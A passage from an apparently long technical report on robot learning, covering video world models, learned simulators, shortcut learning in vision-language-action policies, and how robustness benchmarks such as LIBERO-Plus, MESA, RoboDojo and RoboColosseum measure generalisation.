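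The best evidence that scale helps is that generators improve with more varied data. Kang and colleagues' models handled most new combinations once they had seen enough others, and real-world video contains an enormous number of combinations. The main evidence against scale is that the same models did not improve outside their training range, and that the newer models in *Apple-π* still struggle when one physical event leads to another.

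JEPA's clearest advantage is in planning, where it is much faster. *VJEPA* (2026) also cites results in which planning with latent states matched or beat planning with models that reconstruct images. JEPA models are improving quickly. Compared with earlier ones, Balestriero's LeWAM, which trains one model both to predict and to choose actions, raised success rates from 28.6% to 89.7% on tasks with a lot of physical contact and from 10.9% to 46.2% on long tasks. These gains don't show that JEPA is better than generating video, since the comparison was only with other JEPA models.

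These results also do not show that a model will learn physics if it predicts latent states instead of pixels. LeWorldModel predicts latent states, but it failed when the background changed colour. This result is especially credible because LeCun and other developers of JEPA models published it themselves. V-JEPA 2's lead on IntPhys 2 is small, and the models compared differed in training data and size as well as in what they predicted. A fair test would train both kinds of model on the same videos, then repeat Kang and colleagues' experiment by testing them at speeds outside the training range.

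Both sides may also be wrong about what is missing, as the title of *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025) suggests. Motamed and colleagues mention a related argument, that a network that learns only from observation can't easily tell causes from correlations because it has no data on the effects of its own interventions. Surprise ratios improved after training on alternative actions, which gives this argument some support. Images also leave out some facts. When a ball's width was within a pixel of a gap's, Kang and colleagues' model generated a plausible video with the wrong outcome. A larger model using the same camera still couldn't determine whether the ball fits, though a robot with a sense of touch could.

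### Testing a policy in a learned simulator

Developers can also use a predictor to test a policy. The policy chooses an action, the predictor generates the next camera image, the policy responds to that image, and so on. These tests can't injure anyone, and a developer can run thousands of them overnight. The survey *Robotic Video World Models* (2026) lists this among the main uses of video models in robotics but warns that the models often generate physically implausible frames.

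Random mistakes would be tolerable, but a policy and a simulator that learned from the same recordings are likely to share mistakes, which is worse. For example, if no driver in the recordings ever met a fire hose lying across the road, the policy may not have learned to stop for one, and the simulator has no example of what happens when a car drives over it. If the simulator generalises like the models in Kang and colleagues' study, it will imitate the closest familiar case, a car driving along an ordinary road, and the test will show the car continuing safely.

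As an invented example, suppose a policy fails in 100 out of 10,000 situations, and the simulator is wrong about 5% of situations. If the simulator's errors are unrelated to the policy's failures, it will miss about 5 of the 100 failures. If its errors are concentrated in the unfamiliar situations where the policy also fails, it could miss 80 of them with the same overall error rate. The developer would then conclude that the policy fails in 0.2% of situations when the true figure is 1%.

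Recordings of skilled people also give a simulator little basis for predicting a dropped glass or a crash. *A Physics-Grounded Benchmark for Multi-Agent Dynamics in World Models* (2026) notes that current models often violate conservation of momentum in collisions. Some models built to generate crashes avoid this problem by taking each vehicle's position over time as an input. But a simulator given these positions in advance can't show whether the policy would have avoided the crash by braking earlier.

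A learned simulator can still be useful. Baraldi and colleagues describe a driving system, Drive-WM, whose planner handled unfamiliar situations better after training on generated videos. Developers can also reduce the overlap in errors by training the simulator on data the policy never saw, especially failed runs, or by combining it with a conventional physics engine, whose faults don't come from gaps in the recordings. Developers can often check a simulated failure with a real trial, but a pass is harder to check, particularly in situations too dangerous to stage, and it means little where the simulator has no relevant data.

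## Experiments on what robot policies rely on

To find out which cues a policy depends on, researchers change only one thing in the scene or the instruction and watch where the robot goes. Pfungst tested Hans the same way.

### The brake light

The best-known example is a thought experiment in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019), in which two identical networks learn to drive from the same recordings. Only the first network's camera image includes the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. Both networks fit the recordings well, but only the second can drive, because the first has learned to brake when the light is on.

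An example with invented numbers shows why training doesn't catch this. Suppose the recordings have 1,000 frames and include five stops, and the driver brakes for 20 frames at each one. The light comes on one frame after the driver starts braking and goes off one frame after the driver releases the pedal. The rule "brake when the light is on" is wrong in two frames per stop, or 10 in total, so it is 99% accurate. But one of the two frames it gets wrong at each stop is the one where braking has to begin. Once the network is driving, nobody else presses the pedal, so the light never comes on and the car never brakes.

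The light correlates with braking because the driver's earlier braking turned it on, and the reason for braking, such as a pedestrian in the road, is usually still there a moment later. The light itself has no effect on the driver. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) describes such a hazard as a hidden common cause of the braking and the light. The correlation also holds in held-out recordings, because a person is driving in those too. It fails only when the network's own actions control the light.

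One sign of this problem is that a policy gets worse when it receives more information. de Haan and colleagues added the previous action to the input in five simple control tasks. In the video game Pong, the policy with this extra input was better at predicting demonstrations held back from training, but it played worse. They also cite a driving experiment by Wang and colleagues in a realistic video game. A network that received the car's recent path predicted the demonstrations better than one that didn't, but it drove about half as far and had about twice as many collisions (6.5 against 3.4, with large variation between runs). Only the Pong test isolates the effect of the previous action, which the researchers added themselves, because a car's recent path also contains other information.

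Their remedy is to work out which inputs actually cause the expert's actions. With *n* inputs there are 2<sup>*n*</sup> possible sets of causes, or about a billion for the 30 inputs they used in Pong. So they trained a single network that can work with any subset, let it act with different subsets, and used the scores to estimate how much each input helps. In another version, they ask the expert what to do in situations where policies using different subsets choose different actions. In Pong and one other game, the first version performed as well as a policy that had never received the misleading cue. But the method needs inputs that each describe one aspect of the scene, and it worked less well when each input combined several aspects. It also has to let policies with the wrong causes act, which could be dangerous on a road. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation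 Histories* (2020) avoids this by dealing only with policies that copy their previous action, which makes it possible to train on recordings alone.

### Datasets that tie the task to the camera

With robot arms, the misleading cue is often the camera angle or the background. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) examined Open X-Embodiment, a collection of over a million robot recordings. It combines many smaller datasets that different teams recorded with their own robots, rooms and tasks. The images within each dataset vary far less than those in ordinary image collections, and the datasets hardly overlap. A policy can therefore use the background to identify which dataset a scene resembles, which narrows down the task. When the researchers told three policies trained on the collection to put a spoon on a towel, all three made the movements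 for picking up a Coke can, a task from a different dataset.

They also offer a simple theory. Let *u* stand for what matters to the task, such as the instruction and the object's position, and *v* for what doesn't, such as the viewpoint. Suppose two equally large datasets have no values of *u* or *v* in common, and that *u* and *v* vary independently within each. A measure of how closely *u* and *v* are linked overall, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (each determines the other), is then

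4/(*C* + 4),

where *C* is the total variety of *u* and *v* within the two datasets, in bits. If each dataset has one task and one viewpoint, *C* is 0 and the measure is 1. If each has four equally common tasks and four equally common viewpoints, *C* is 8 and the measure falls to 1/3. It falls to 0 if the datasets overlap completely.

However, this measure can be misleading. In the example with four viewpoints, the viewpoint still identifies a scene's dataset with certainty, but the information it gives about the task is a smaller share of the total information. The theory alone therefore doesn't establish that variety without overlap weakens the shortcut.

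Experiments suggest that the way training data is varied affects how much a robot policy relies on viewpoint. Xing and colleagues used LIBERO, a popular set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. In training, they paired each of two ranges of viewpoints with a different set of object positions, then swapped the pairs in the test. When the viewpoints were more varied or the two ranges were closer together, all three policies they tested went from relying completely on the viewpoint to having at least some success. But when they increased the number of viewpoints from 2 to 10 by giving every task its own, one policy's success in the swapped scenes dropped to zero.

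In a test on a real arm, π<sub>0</sub>, a VLA from Physical Intelligence, was fine-tuned on recordings of two objects, each filmed from a different viewpoint. When the viewpoints were swapped, it succeeded 20% of the time. Adding recordings of a third object from both viewpoints raised this to 75%, even though the first two objects were still filmed from only one viewpoint each. Using artificial images of each scene from the other viewpoint instead raised the success rate to 55%.

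The researchers chose the pairs, so the swap isolates the effect of viewpoint. The Coke can test is less specific because the robot, room and camera all differ between datasets. Xing and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't identified which cues policies pick up from the full collection.

### Fitting the data without the instruction

If a policy can infer the task from the scene, it shouldn't need an instruction. *LangForce* (Lian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training a VLA on camera images alone. On two large sets of real recordings, its loss fell to 0.13, compared with 0.08 for the same model with instructions. In SimplerEnv, a simulator whose scenes look different from the recordings, the image-only policy succeeded almost 0% of the time, compared with 55.2% for the policy with instructions.

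They explain the good fit with an inequality. If ℓ is the instruction, *a* the action and *v* the image, then

*I*(ℓ; *a* | *v*) ≤ *H*(ℓ | *v*).

The left side measures how much the instruction reveals about the action once the image is known, and the right side measures how uncertain the instruction is given the image. If every scene with a closed cabinet comes with the instruction to open it, the right side is zero, and the policy can't reduce its loss by using the instruction.

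Results on LIBERO fit this well. In three of its four groups of tasks, each scene goes with one task, and the image-only policy succeeded 86% to 99.6% of the time. In the fourth, LIBERO-Goal, several tasks share the same scene. The image-only policy succeeded 9.8% of the time on this group, about what guessing among its ten tasks would give, while the policy with instructions succeeded 97.4% of the time.

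This design tests how much a policy could infer from images alone. It doesn't show that a policy trained with instructions ignores them, and the 55.2% in SimplerEnv suggests that such a policy sometimes uses them.

Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, tested policies trained in the usual way. They left the scene unchanged but named a different object within the robot's reach. In LIBERO, four policies went for the old target in 86.5% to 98.3% of trials and for the newly named one in 0.5% to 13%. Two of the four had also learned to predict video, which evidently didn't prevent the problem. On real robots, π<sub>0.5</sub>, the successor to π<sub>0</sub>, went for the old target in 80.8% of trials, and GR00T N1.7, another VLA, did so in 94.2%.

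The instructions did have some effect. On the same group of LIBERO tasks, an unrelated sentence cut π<sub>0.5</sub>'s success from 98.2% to 64.9%. Linear probes could identify the newly named object from the policies' activations. Like the image classifiers that detected the photograph but answered from the digit, the policies contained information that rarely determined their output.

### Following the instruction to the wrong place

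Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, found policies with nearly the opposite fault. They ran two tests on six VLAs and recorded where the gripper first closed. In the first, they kept the instruction and swapped the named object with another one. In the second, they kept the scene and named a different object, which was not where it had been in its own training recordings. The results for four of the policies were:

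| Where the gripper first closed | OpenVLA-OFT | SmolVLA | π<sub>0</sub> | π<sub>0.5</sub> |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Object moved:* its old place | 100% | 100% | 98.5% | 60.5% |
| *Object moved:* the object itself | 0% | 0% | 0% | 21% |
| *New request:* place of the scene's usual target | 100% | 83.5% | 0% | 18% |
| *New request:* place where the named object was in training | 0% | 15% | 98.5% | 78.5% |
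| *New request:* the named object itself | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1% |

The first test puts the moved-mug example into practice, and most of the policies behaved as expected under the strong form of the claim. The second test separates two shortcuts. OpenVLA-OFT and SmolVLA mostly went to the scene's usual target regardless of the instruction. π<sub>0</sub> and π<sub>0.5</sub> usually responded to the new object name, but went to where that object had been in training, even though a different object was now there.

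The image overrides the instruction in some experiments, and the reverse happens in others. Both can be true because a policy can use an image either to recognise a familiar scene or to find an object. A policy with the scene shortcut recognises the scene and repeats the usual movement, while one with the instruction shortcut uses the object's name to retrieve a remembered location. Neither reliably finds the named object in the current image. In the training recordings, both shortcuts lead to the same place as finding the object would, so the loss barely distinguishes between the three methods, and models can differ in which one they follow when the methods disagree.

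A different experiment supports this explanation. Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, gave trained policies an empty instruction. On LIBERO tasks where the scene identifies the target, OpenVLA-OFT's success rate fell only from 99.2% to 96%, while π<sub>0.5</sub>'s fell from 92% to 22%. We would expect this if OpenVLA-OFT relies on the scene and π<sub>0.5</sub> on the instruction, though an empty instruction could also cause errors because it is unfamiliar.

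The two teams still disagree about π<sub>0.5</sub>. Jiang and colleagues found that it usually took the old target, whereas Zhang and colleagues found that it usually went to the new target's training location. The layout of the LIBERO scenes may explain part of this, because each target in this group of tasks has one of only two training locations. If the old and new targets share a location, a policy that goes to the new target's training location will find the old target there, and the two shortcuts look identical. The targets in each of Zhang and colleagues' pairs had different training locations. But most of Jiang and colleagues' pairs would have to share a location to account for a rate of 86.5%, so there may be other reasons, such as differences in how the teams fine-tuned the policy.

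### Looking inside the policies

Zhang and colleagues also investigated why π<sub>0.5</sub> sometimes reached the moved object. The instruction can influence the movement by two routes. The part of the network that processes the image can take in the object's name, and the part that generates movements then reads the result. The movement part can also read the instruction directly.

They blocked one route at a time in 200 trials with moved objects. With both routes open, the gripper reached the object in 29 trials, not counting cases that a shortcut could explain. That number fell to 0 when they blocked the route through the image and rose to 64 when they blocked the direct route. When the objects were in their usual places, the policy still reached them in 199 of 200 trials with the direct route blocked.

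π<sub>0.5</sub> has therefore learned to find a named object in the current image, and this does influence its movements, but the remembered location usually wins. That fits neither form of the claim neatly, because the policy has a better method than the heuristic but doesn't use it reliably even in an ordinary situation. In π<sub>0</sub>, blocking either route didn't help the arm reach the moved object, so the same outward failure can have different causes.

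This suggested a correction that needs no retraining. π<sub>0.5</sub> builds up each movement in small steps. If *v* is the step it would normally take, *v*<sub>g</sub> the contribution of the object's name through the main camera image, and *v*<sub>d</sub> the contribution of the direct route, the corrected step is

*v* + 5*v*<sub>g</sub> − *v*<sub>d</sub>.

With the correction, task success on a larger set of trials with moved objects rose from 16.6% to 40.8%, while success on the original tasks fell slightly, from 96.7% to 95.2%. In a separate test with objects more than 30 cm from their usual places, success rose only from 6% to 13%. The correction didn't help with the barbecue sauce, which the policy had trouble finding by name.

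Grant and colleagues intervened more drastically, recording a policy's activations during one task and inserting them while the policy faced a different scene and instruction. In 99.6% of 1,968 episodes, π<sub>0.5</sub> followed the path of the recorded task. The effect was much weaker in SmolVLA (52.1%) and GR00T N1.5 (57%). In a similar test on a real arm, they moved the object 10 to 15 cm after making the recording. In all 50 trials, the arm went to the recorded position and grasped either the wrong block or nothing.

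These activations evidently encode positions in the workspace rather than an object to look for. The result is weaker evidence about how π<sub>0.5</sub> normally chooses a target, because the researchers overwrote two of the last layers before the output at every step, so the current image had little chance to affect the movement.

The training data don't fully determine which shortcut a policy learns. In *When Listening Becomes Easier*, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) trained several VLAs on the same two tasks, each filmed from its own viewpoint, and then swapped the viewpoints. π<sub>0</sub> and π<sub>0.5</sub> attempted the wrong task in 99% to 100% of trials, and SmolVLA never did. When they replaced the vision-language model inside SmolVLA with an earlier version, its rate rose to 45%. By blocking information layer by layer, they found that in early layers the image pushed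 the movement towards the wrong task. In SmolVLA, later layers used the instruction to correct this.

SmolVLA still succeeded in only 10% of the swapped trials. Low success after a swap is therefore not enough to prove that a policy relies on a shortcut, because the new viewpoint may make the task harder. Researchers also have to count how often the robot attempts the wrong task.

Many of these policies can often still handle an object once the gripper is near it. In *Correcting Where, Preserving How*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a program called ReGuide that moves the gripper close to the right object and then returns control to the unchanged policy. This raised success on new combinations of familiar elements by up to 56.8 percentage points in simulation and 75 points on a real arm. ReGuide gets the object's position from a separate system, so these gains don't show that the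 policy could have found the object itself.

### Remedies during training

Lian and colleagues changed the training objective to reward a policy when the image and its planned action together predict the instruction better than the image alone does. This raised the success rate in SimplerEnv from 55.2% to 66.5%. Three methods from autumn 2026 instead change how the policy uses images.

Gerigk and colleagues make it harder for a policy to identify the task from visual cues. They train a small classifier to predict the task from the policy's image features, while training the policy to change those features so that the prediction fails. This makes the instruction a more reliable guide to the task than the image. In the swapped-viewpoint test, π<sub>0</sub>'s success rate rose from 0% to 48%, and it stopped attempting the wrong task. On a real robot, the success rate of a SmolVLA variant that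 had relied entirely on the colour of a cup and the background rose from 0% to 100%.

The method was less reliable with π<sub>0.5</sub>. In one of three training runs, the model still used the shortcut in about 90% of trials, and average success with the original viewpoints fell from 66% to 45%. The tests covered only two tasks. The researchers also tuned the method's strength for each model partly by measuring success in swapped scenes, which a developer unaware of the shortcut couldn't do.

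In *Breaking the Vision–Action Shortcut*, Lin, Shailesh and colleagues (2026) restrict what the movement part of the network receives from the camera. This part first learns without images, from the instruction, the robot's current state and the position its gripper should reach. Visual information then reaches it only through 100 small units that must also predict this position. Across four policies, success on altered LIBERO scenes rose by 3.87 to 10.70 percentage points. Restoring the movement part's direct access to the image lowered success for one policy from 71.9% to 67.7%, so the restriction itself contributes to the gain.

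On a real robot, the method raised the success rate by 16.7 points under new lighting, 16.7 with a changed camera set-up and 13.3 with distracting objects. But it also raised it by 13.3 points under the training conditions, so much of the improvement may come from a generally better policy rather than less reliance on shortcuts. Even with the method, the robot succeeded in fewer than half of the trials with the changed camera set-up.

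A third idea is to have the policy predict what will happen next, which should encourage it to represent the objects and the progress of the task. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that prediction alone wasn't enough. In swapped-viewpoint tests, a policy trained to predict ordinary video features had 0% success and usually attempted the wrong task. A future image also reflects the viewpoint and background, so a policy can predict it well while relying on them.

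They then trained an encoder to ignore such differences by showing it the same movements with altered viewpoints, backgrounds and image quality. When the policy predicted this encoder's output, success rose to 44%. Removing similar visual information from the policy's representation of the present raised success to 58%.

A comparison on a real robot helps to separate the effect of prediction from that of the encoder. The robot followed the instruction in 80.2% of swapped trials with the full method, up from 29.7% with the basic policy. A version that used the encoder's description of the present instead of the future reached 83.3%, and neither version attempted the wrong task. Prediction was unnecessary for removing this shortcut, although it added about 5 points when the researchers changed the visual conditions. The method also helped with moving shadows and clutter that the encoder had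 never learned to ignore. But Kim and colleagues note that it addresses only visual cues, so a policy could still rely on the usual arrangement of the objects or the habits of the person who recorded the demonstrations.

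## Stress tests of robots in simulation and in the real world

Stress tests measure how much of a policy's success depends on familiar conditions, which swapping two objects can't do, though it can show which cue the policy follows. Researchers take tasks that the policy already passes, change one thing, such as the lighting, and run the policy again. If it succeeded in 490 of 500 runs before the change and in 340 of 500 afterwards, its success rate fell by 30 percentage points. The comparison is fair only if the changed task is still possible, so someone has to check the new scenes.

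### Why LIBERO scores stopped being informative

Most simulated stress tests build on LIBERO, a set of robot-arm tasks from 2023. Developers usually report results for four groups of ten tasks, with 50 runs per task. OpenVLA, an early open-source VLA, averaged 76.5%. Many later policies score above 95%.

*LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu et al., 2025) points out that LIBERO tests policies on their training tasks, with the same instructions, objects, backgrounds and goals. The objects' starting positions differ too little for a person to notice. A policy can therefore pass by repeating a memorised movement.

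Moving the objects farther made the three tested policies fail most of the time. On the LIBERO-Goal tasks, π<sub>0.5</sub> still succeeded 38% of the time, while OpenVLA and π<sub>0</sub> scored 0. OpenVLA and π<sub>0</sub> failed completely once an object was more than 0.2 simulator units from its usual place, and π<sub>0.5</sub> failed completely at about 0.4. In another test, a policy that could put a bowl on the stove and turn the stove on failed when given a single instruction to do both.

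These results reveal little about what the same policies could learn from better data, because a policy can fit LIBERO's demonstrations largely without learning to locate objects. *MESA* (Wilcox, Chang and colleagues, 2026) makes this objection to the follow-ups to LIBERO, and adds that a test cannot rank policies if they all score near zero.

### Seven kinds of change

LIBERO-Plus, another test from 2025, separates policies better. It has 10,030 altered tasks covering seven kinds of change. The table shows success rates for four policies. The first three columns come from Yin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SimpleMemVLA*, and include their own policy of that name. The last column pools the counts of successful runs in Higham, Izzo and colleagues (2026), *Is Success All You Need?*

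| What changed | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | SimpleMemVLA | π<sub>0.5</sub> |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera viewpoint | 0.8% | 56.4% | 76.9% | 68.8% |
| Robot's starting pose | 3.5% | 31.9% | 68.4% | 79.6% |
| Wording of the instruction | 23.0% | 79.5% | 68.6% | 86.3% |
| Lighting | 8.1% | 88.7% | 96.4% | 96.3% |
| Background | 34.8% | 93.3% | 96.8% | 96.2% |
| Image noise | 15.2% | 75.8% | 74.2% | 88.4% |
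| Object layout | 28.5% | 74.2% | 78.0% | 87.5% |
| All 10,030 tasks | 15.6% | 69.6% | 78.4% | 85.2% |

Newer policies now rarely fail when only the lighting or background changes, but they still fail in roughly a quarter to a third of tasks when the camera moves, and in a fifth to a third when the arm starts from a different pose. This makes sense because new lighting leaves the required movement unchanged, while a new viewpoint changes how positions in the image relate to positions on the table.

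Two rows are harder to interpret. One is the rewording row, because a policy that recognises the task from the scene will pass any test of rewording. The other is the object layout row, where OpenVLA-OFT's 74.2% seems to conflict with the earlier finding that the policy went to the old location in every trial after two objects had swapped places. The layout changes in LIBERO-Plus probably often leave the target close to where the policy expects it.

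### Changes while the robot is moving

*LIBERO-Pro2.0* (October 2026) added changes that happen during a run, such as an object moving after the arm has started reaching for it. It includes 22 kinds of change made before a run and 20 made during one. Across 17 policies and eight test tasks, changes before a run lowered success rates by an average of 32 points, and changes during a run lowered them by an average of 26.5.

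The same kind of change can have very different effects depending on when it happens. One policy, LingBot-VA, succeeded 56.7% of the time when the container it had to put something in was in a new position from the start, but only 29.2% when the container moved during the run. With camera changes, it succeeded only 6.3% of the time when the view was different from the start, but 60.8% when the view changed during the run, perhaps because the robot had already done part of the task with the familiar view.

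The researchers tested whether policies use what they see after a change by freezing the camera image just before it. In undisturbed runs, OpenVLA-OFT's success rate was 51.5 points higher with live images than with frozen ones. When the target object moved, live images raised the success rate only from 0% to 5.4%. The policy uses its camera, but mainly to carry out the movement it was already making.

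Taking new observations more often did not reliably raise success. Across five kinds of change, average success was 21.6% when policies carried out all their planned actions before taking a new observation, 24.1% when they carried out half, and 19.2% when they carried out an eighth. Pausing the robot after the disturbance worked better. It raised success by 19 to 28 percentage points for four of five policies, but lowered OpenVLA-OFT's by 16.

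Some combinations of changes had much larger effects than either change alone. π<sub>0.5</sub> succeeded 70% of the time with one change and 92.5% with another. If the two caused failures independently, we would expect about 65% with both, but the result was 12.5%. All five policies in this experiment scored between 9% and 13% on three such combinations. For such different policies, these scores are suspiciously close to 12.5%, which is exactly one task in eight. The combinations may have made seven of the eight tasks practically impossible. The manual checks covered 1,648 scenes, nearly all the possible pairings of LIBERO's 40 tasks with a single change, so they apparently did not include the combinations.

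### Poor runs that count as successes

Clean and clumsy runs also count equally toward a success rate. Higham and colleagues therefore looked only at successful runs on LIBERO-Plus and measured how long they took, how jerkily the arm moved and how much the gripper opened and closed. In one run with a new camera angle, π<sub>0.5</sub> dropped a bowl and picked it up again, and the run still counted as a success.

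On one group of tasks with new camera angles, π<sub>0.5</sub> and another VLA, VLANeXt, had similar success rates of 69.7% and 68.0%. But π<sub>0.5</sub>'s successful runs typically took 22.5% longer than with the original angles and involved 37.8% more gripper movement, compared with 4.2% and 2.5% for VLANeXt. Across all conditions, larger falls in success tended to accompany more gripper movement in successful runs, but the correlation was only moderate (0.56).

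This doesn't necessarily make π<sub>0.5</sub> the worse policy. If it drops a bowl and recovers, the run counts as a long, untidy success. If a policy can't recover, it fails, and the comparison of successful runs excludes that run. For safety, the number of drops matters in either case, but neither the success rate nor the average quality of successful runs measures it directly.

### Training on more varied scenes

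Wilcox and colleagues put several objects and several places to put them in every scene of their benchmark, MESA, so that a policy cannot infer the task from the image. They trained seven kinds of policy on about 7,000 simulated demonstrations for a single arm and about 7,000 for a pair of arms. π<sub>0.5</sub> did best, with average success rates of 52.0% with one arm and 48.7% with two.

In one single-arm test, the target objects were on the half of the table where they had never been during training. π<sub>0.5</sub> succeeded 68.6% of the time. Its failure to find moved objects in LIBERO therefore at least partly reflects its training data and is not a fixed limit of the model.

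New categories of object were much harder. π<sub>0.5</sub>'s success fell from 62.8% on familiar single-arm tasks to 26.4%. To find out why, the researchers also counted runs in which the robot completed a different task from the one requested. If *S* is the share of runs that complete the right task and *D* the share that complete a wrong one, the language-following rate is

*L* = *S*/(*S* + *D*).

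For π<sub>0.5</sub>, *L* was 87.6% on familiar tasks and 44.1% with new categories, so with new categories, what it completed was usually the wrong thing. An agent built on GPT-6.1 Sol, a general-purpose model with no training on these tasks, did not have this problem. In the two-arm tests, the agent succeeded 41.2% of the time on familiar tasks and 52.4% with new categories, compared with 18.6% for π<sub>0.5</sub> with new categories. The agent was much weaker at passing objects from one arm to the other.

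### Physical trials

Simulators leave out much of what makes a real robot fail, such as poorly calibrated cameras, delayed motors and slippery objects. But physical trials are slow, and a result from one laboratory may depend on its table and lighting. RoboArena (2025) addressed this by spreading the trials over seven academic institutions, where evaluators chose their own tasks and ran two anonymous policies one after the other in the same scene. Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *RoboColosseum* that the ranking from its 612 comparisons was closer to an exhaustive reference ranking than rankings from the usual single-site tests were. All the trials used the same type of robot arm.

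By contrast, *RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) standardised its test conditions. It has 18 physical tasks and 42 simulated ones. The physical tasks use three kinds of two-armed robot with fixed lighting and cameras, and the evaluator matches the scene to a stored picture before each trial. Policies had 100 demonstrations of most tasks. The only *zero-shot* results, meaning results on tasks for which a policy had no demonstrations, come from a group of simulated tasks that require familiar skills in new contexts. The best policy succeeded on these 1.67% of the time.

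RoboColosseum, from November 2026, is the largest of the three projects. It has over 100 robots in five countries, although the test sites it describes are in Singapore, Malaysia and China. Between September 17 and October 28, its evaluators made 5,699 zero-shot comparisons at 124 sites, including homes, food courts and factories. They tested five VLAs and three general-purpose models. In separate trials, the VLAs received 100 demonstrations of each task, recorded at the test site.

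| Physical trials | Demonstrations per task | Best success rate |
|---|---|---|
| RoboDojo, 18 tasks | 100 | 12.8% |
| RoboColosseum, tasks chosen by evaluators | none | 13% in any category of task |
| RoboColosseum, 15 tasks with robot arms | 100 | 82.4% to 93.6%, depending on the robot |
| RoboColosseum, 5 tasks with a humanoid | 100 | 0% |

Experts operating RoboDojo's robots by remote control completed every physical task, so the tasks are feasible with that hardware. These operators had also helped to record the training data. RoboDojo's tasks are harder on the whole than those in RoboColosseum's trials with demonstrations. π<sub>0.5</sub> stacked bowls 60% of the time in RoboDojo and 92% in RoboColosseum. RoboDojo also includes plugging in a charger, which π<sub>0.5</sub> never managed. In a simulated task with a key, many policies failed to line up the key but made the insertion movement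 anyway.

Zero-shot success depended strongly on task difficulty. It was 30.7% on tasks that evaluators rated 1 to 4 out of 10 for difficulty, and 0.4% on those rated 9 or 10. In 901 direct comparisons between a general-purpose model and a VLA, the general-purpose model got further in 394, the VLA got further in 265, and the rest were tied.

### How far simulated rankings match real ones

Developers mostly use simulators to choose between policies, so a simulator with unrealistic success rates is still useful if it ranks the policies correctly. Wilcox and colleagues found that MESA's rankings were broadly consistent with RoboArena's. This is encouraging, but they compared only a few policies.

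RoboDojo's results are more mixed. It tested ten policies both in simulation and on real robots. The two rankings by average score, which includes credit for partial progress, agree on the order of 31 of the 45 possible pairs. But much of this agreement comes from two policies that hardly ever succeeded in either setting. Without them, the rankings agree on 15 of 28 pairs, about as many as expected by chance. π<sub>0.5</sub> came first among these policies in both settings, while InternVLA-A1 was second on real robots and eighth in simulation.

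This comparison is a demanding test of the simulator, since Chen and colleagues did not design the simulated and physical tasks to match. Several policies also had similar physical scores, so small errors could change their order. Physical rankings also differ from each other, which limits how closely any simulator can be expected to match them. When Nguyen and colleagues split their sites into two random halves, the two halves ranked about 85% of pairs of policies in the same order for two kinds of robot, and 59% for a third, cheaper arm.

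Even if the rankings agreed, a developer could not use them to predict how often a robot will fail. OpenVLA-OFT scored 97.1% on LIBERO but succeeded in only 0.02% of RoboDojo's simulated runs, even after training on RoboDojo's demonstrations.

### Better generalisation or a familiar test

LIBERO-Plus scores may have risen from 15.6% to about 85% because policies became better at handling new conditions, or because developers fitted the policies to the benchmark's published list of changes. Developers could do this by training on examples of those changes or by choosing whichever design scores best on them.

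Fitting policies to LIBERO-Plus cannot explain most of the rise in scores. OpenVLA-OFT was already the best policy in the original LIBERO-Plus paper, so nobody had designed it for that test. Its score of 69.6% accounts for 54 of the roughly 70 points. SimpleMemVLA then reached 78.4% after training only on standard LIBERO. *Recompose and Refine Latent Reasoning Flows for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Shi, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy that reuses its own earlier internal reasoning and scored 77.3%, also after training only on standard LIBERO.

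The later gains are more open to doubt, because developers can fit a design to a test without training on it. Higham and colleagues note that VLANeXt's developers tried many designs and chose the one with the highest LIBERO-Plus success rate. Its published score is 83.9%, but pooling the counts from Higham and colleagues' runs gives about 76%. Their runs used a single version trained on all four groups of tasks, which may explain some of the difference.

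The best way to separate the two readings is to train a policy on one list of changes and test it on another. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* tests a version of OpenVLA-OFT that was trained on LIBERO-Plus data. On the new list, this version scored 59.2% for changes made before the run and 63.8% for changes made during it. A version trained only on the original tasks scored 59.3% and 64.3%. At least for this model, training on the old list of changes did not improve performance on the new one.

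Newer policies score higher on the new list, which supports the first reading. For changes made before the start, OpenVLA scored 33.9% and the best policy, MolmoAct2, scored 71.2%. However, the changes lowered MolmoAct2's score by 26 points and OpenVLA's by 31, so most of MolmoAct2's lead comes from being much better at the unchanged tasks. A policy can also be robust to some changes of one kind but not to others. π<sub>0.5</sub> handled 69% of the camera changes in LIBERO-Plus, but it succeeded only 8.1% of the time in the new benchmark's tests of camera calibration.

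Training a policy on a known hazard can remove the failures it causes. The researchers gave π<sub>0.5</sub> further training on eight tasks, with ten demonstrations each, covering five kinds of change. On tasks left out of this training, its average success rate under the same kinds of change rose from 47.9% to 70.1%. Most of the gain came from obstacles in the arm's path, where success rose from 19.8% to 96.3%, so what the policy learned about obstacles carried over to other tasks. When the camera calibration changed, success reached only 20.8%.

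Policies are harder to fit to tests that developers can't see in advance. RoboDojo checks every official entry on hidden layouts as well as the public ones. In RoboColosseum's zero-shot trials, evaluators made up their own tasks with whatever objects were at hand, and the policies that did well were often not the ones that learned best from demonstrations. On one type of arm, π<sub>0.5</sub> ranked last of the five VLAs without demonstrations and first with them. The two sets of trials used different tasks and versions of the policies, so this reversal is only suggestive. Many of the zero-shot tasks were also harder than those in LIBERO-Plus, so the 13% ceiling in the zero-shot trials doesn't show that the gains on LIBERO-Plus were illusory. Running next year's policies on newly invented tasks of similar difficulty would be a better test of whether generalisation is improving.

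## Question tests of the general-purpose models that direct robots

In some robots, a general-purpose model that takes in language and images decides what to do next, and a VLA or an ordinary controller carries it out. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) describes a recent example from Google. Developers list the available controllers as tools, and the general-purpose model monitors the video feed, calls a tool for each step and judges when the step is complete.

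Researchers can test the general-purpose model without a robot. They give it a description, picture or video of a scene and ask what is in the scene or what the robot should do.

### An answer is not an action

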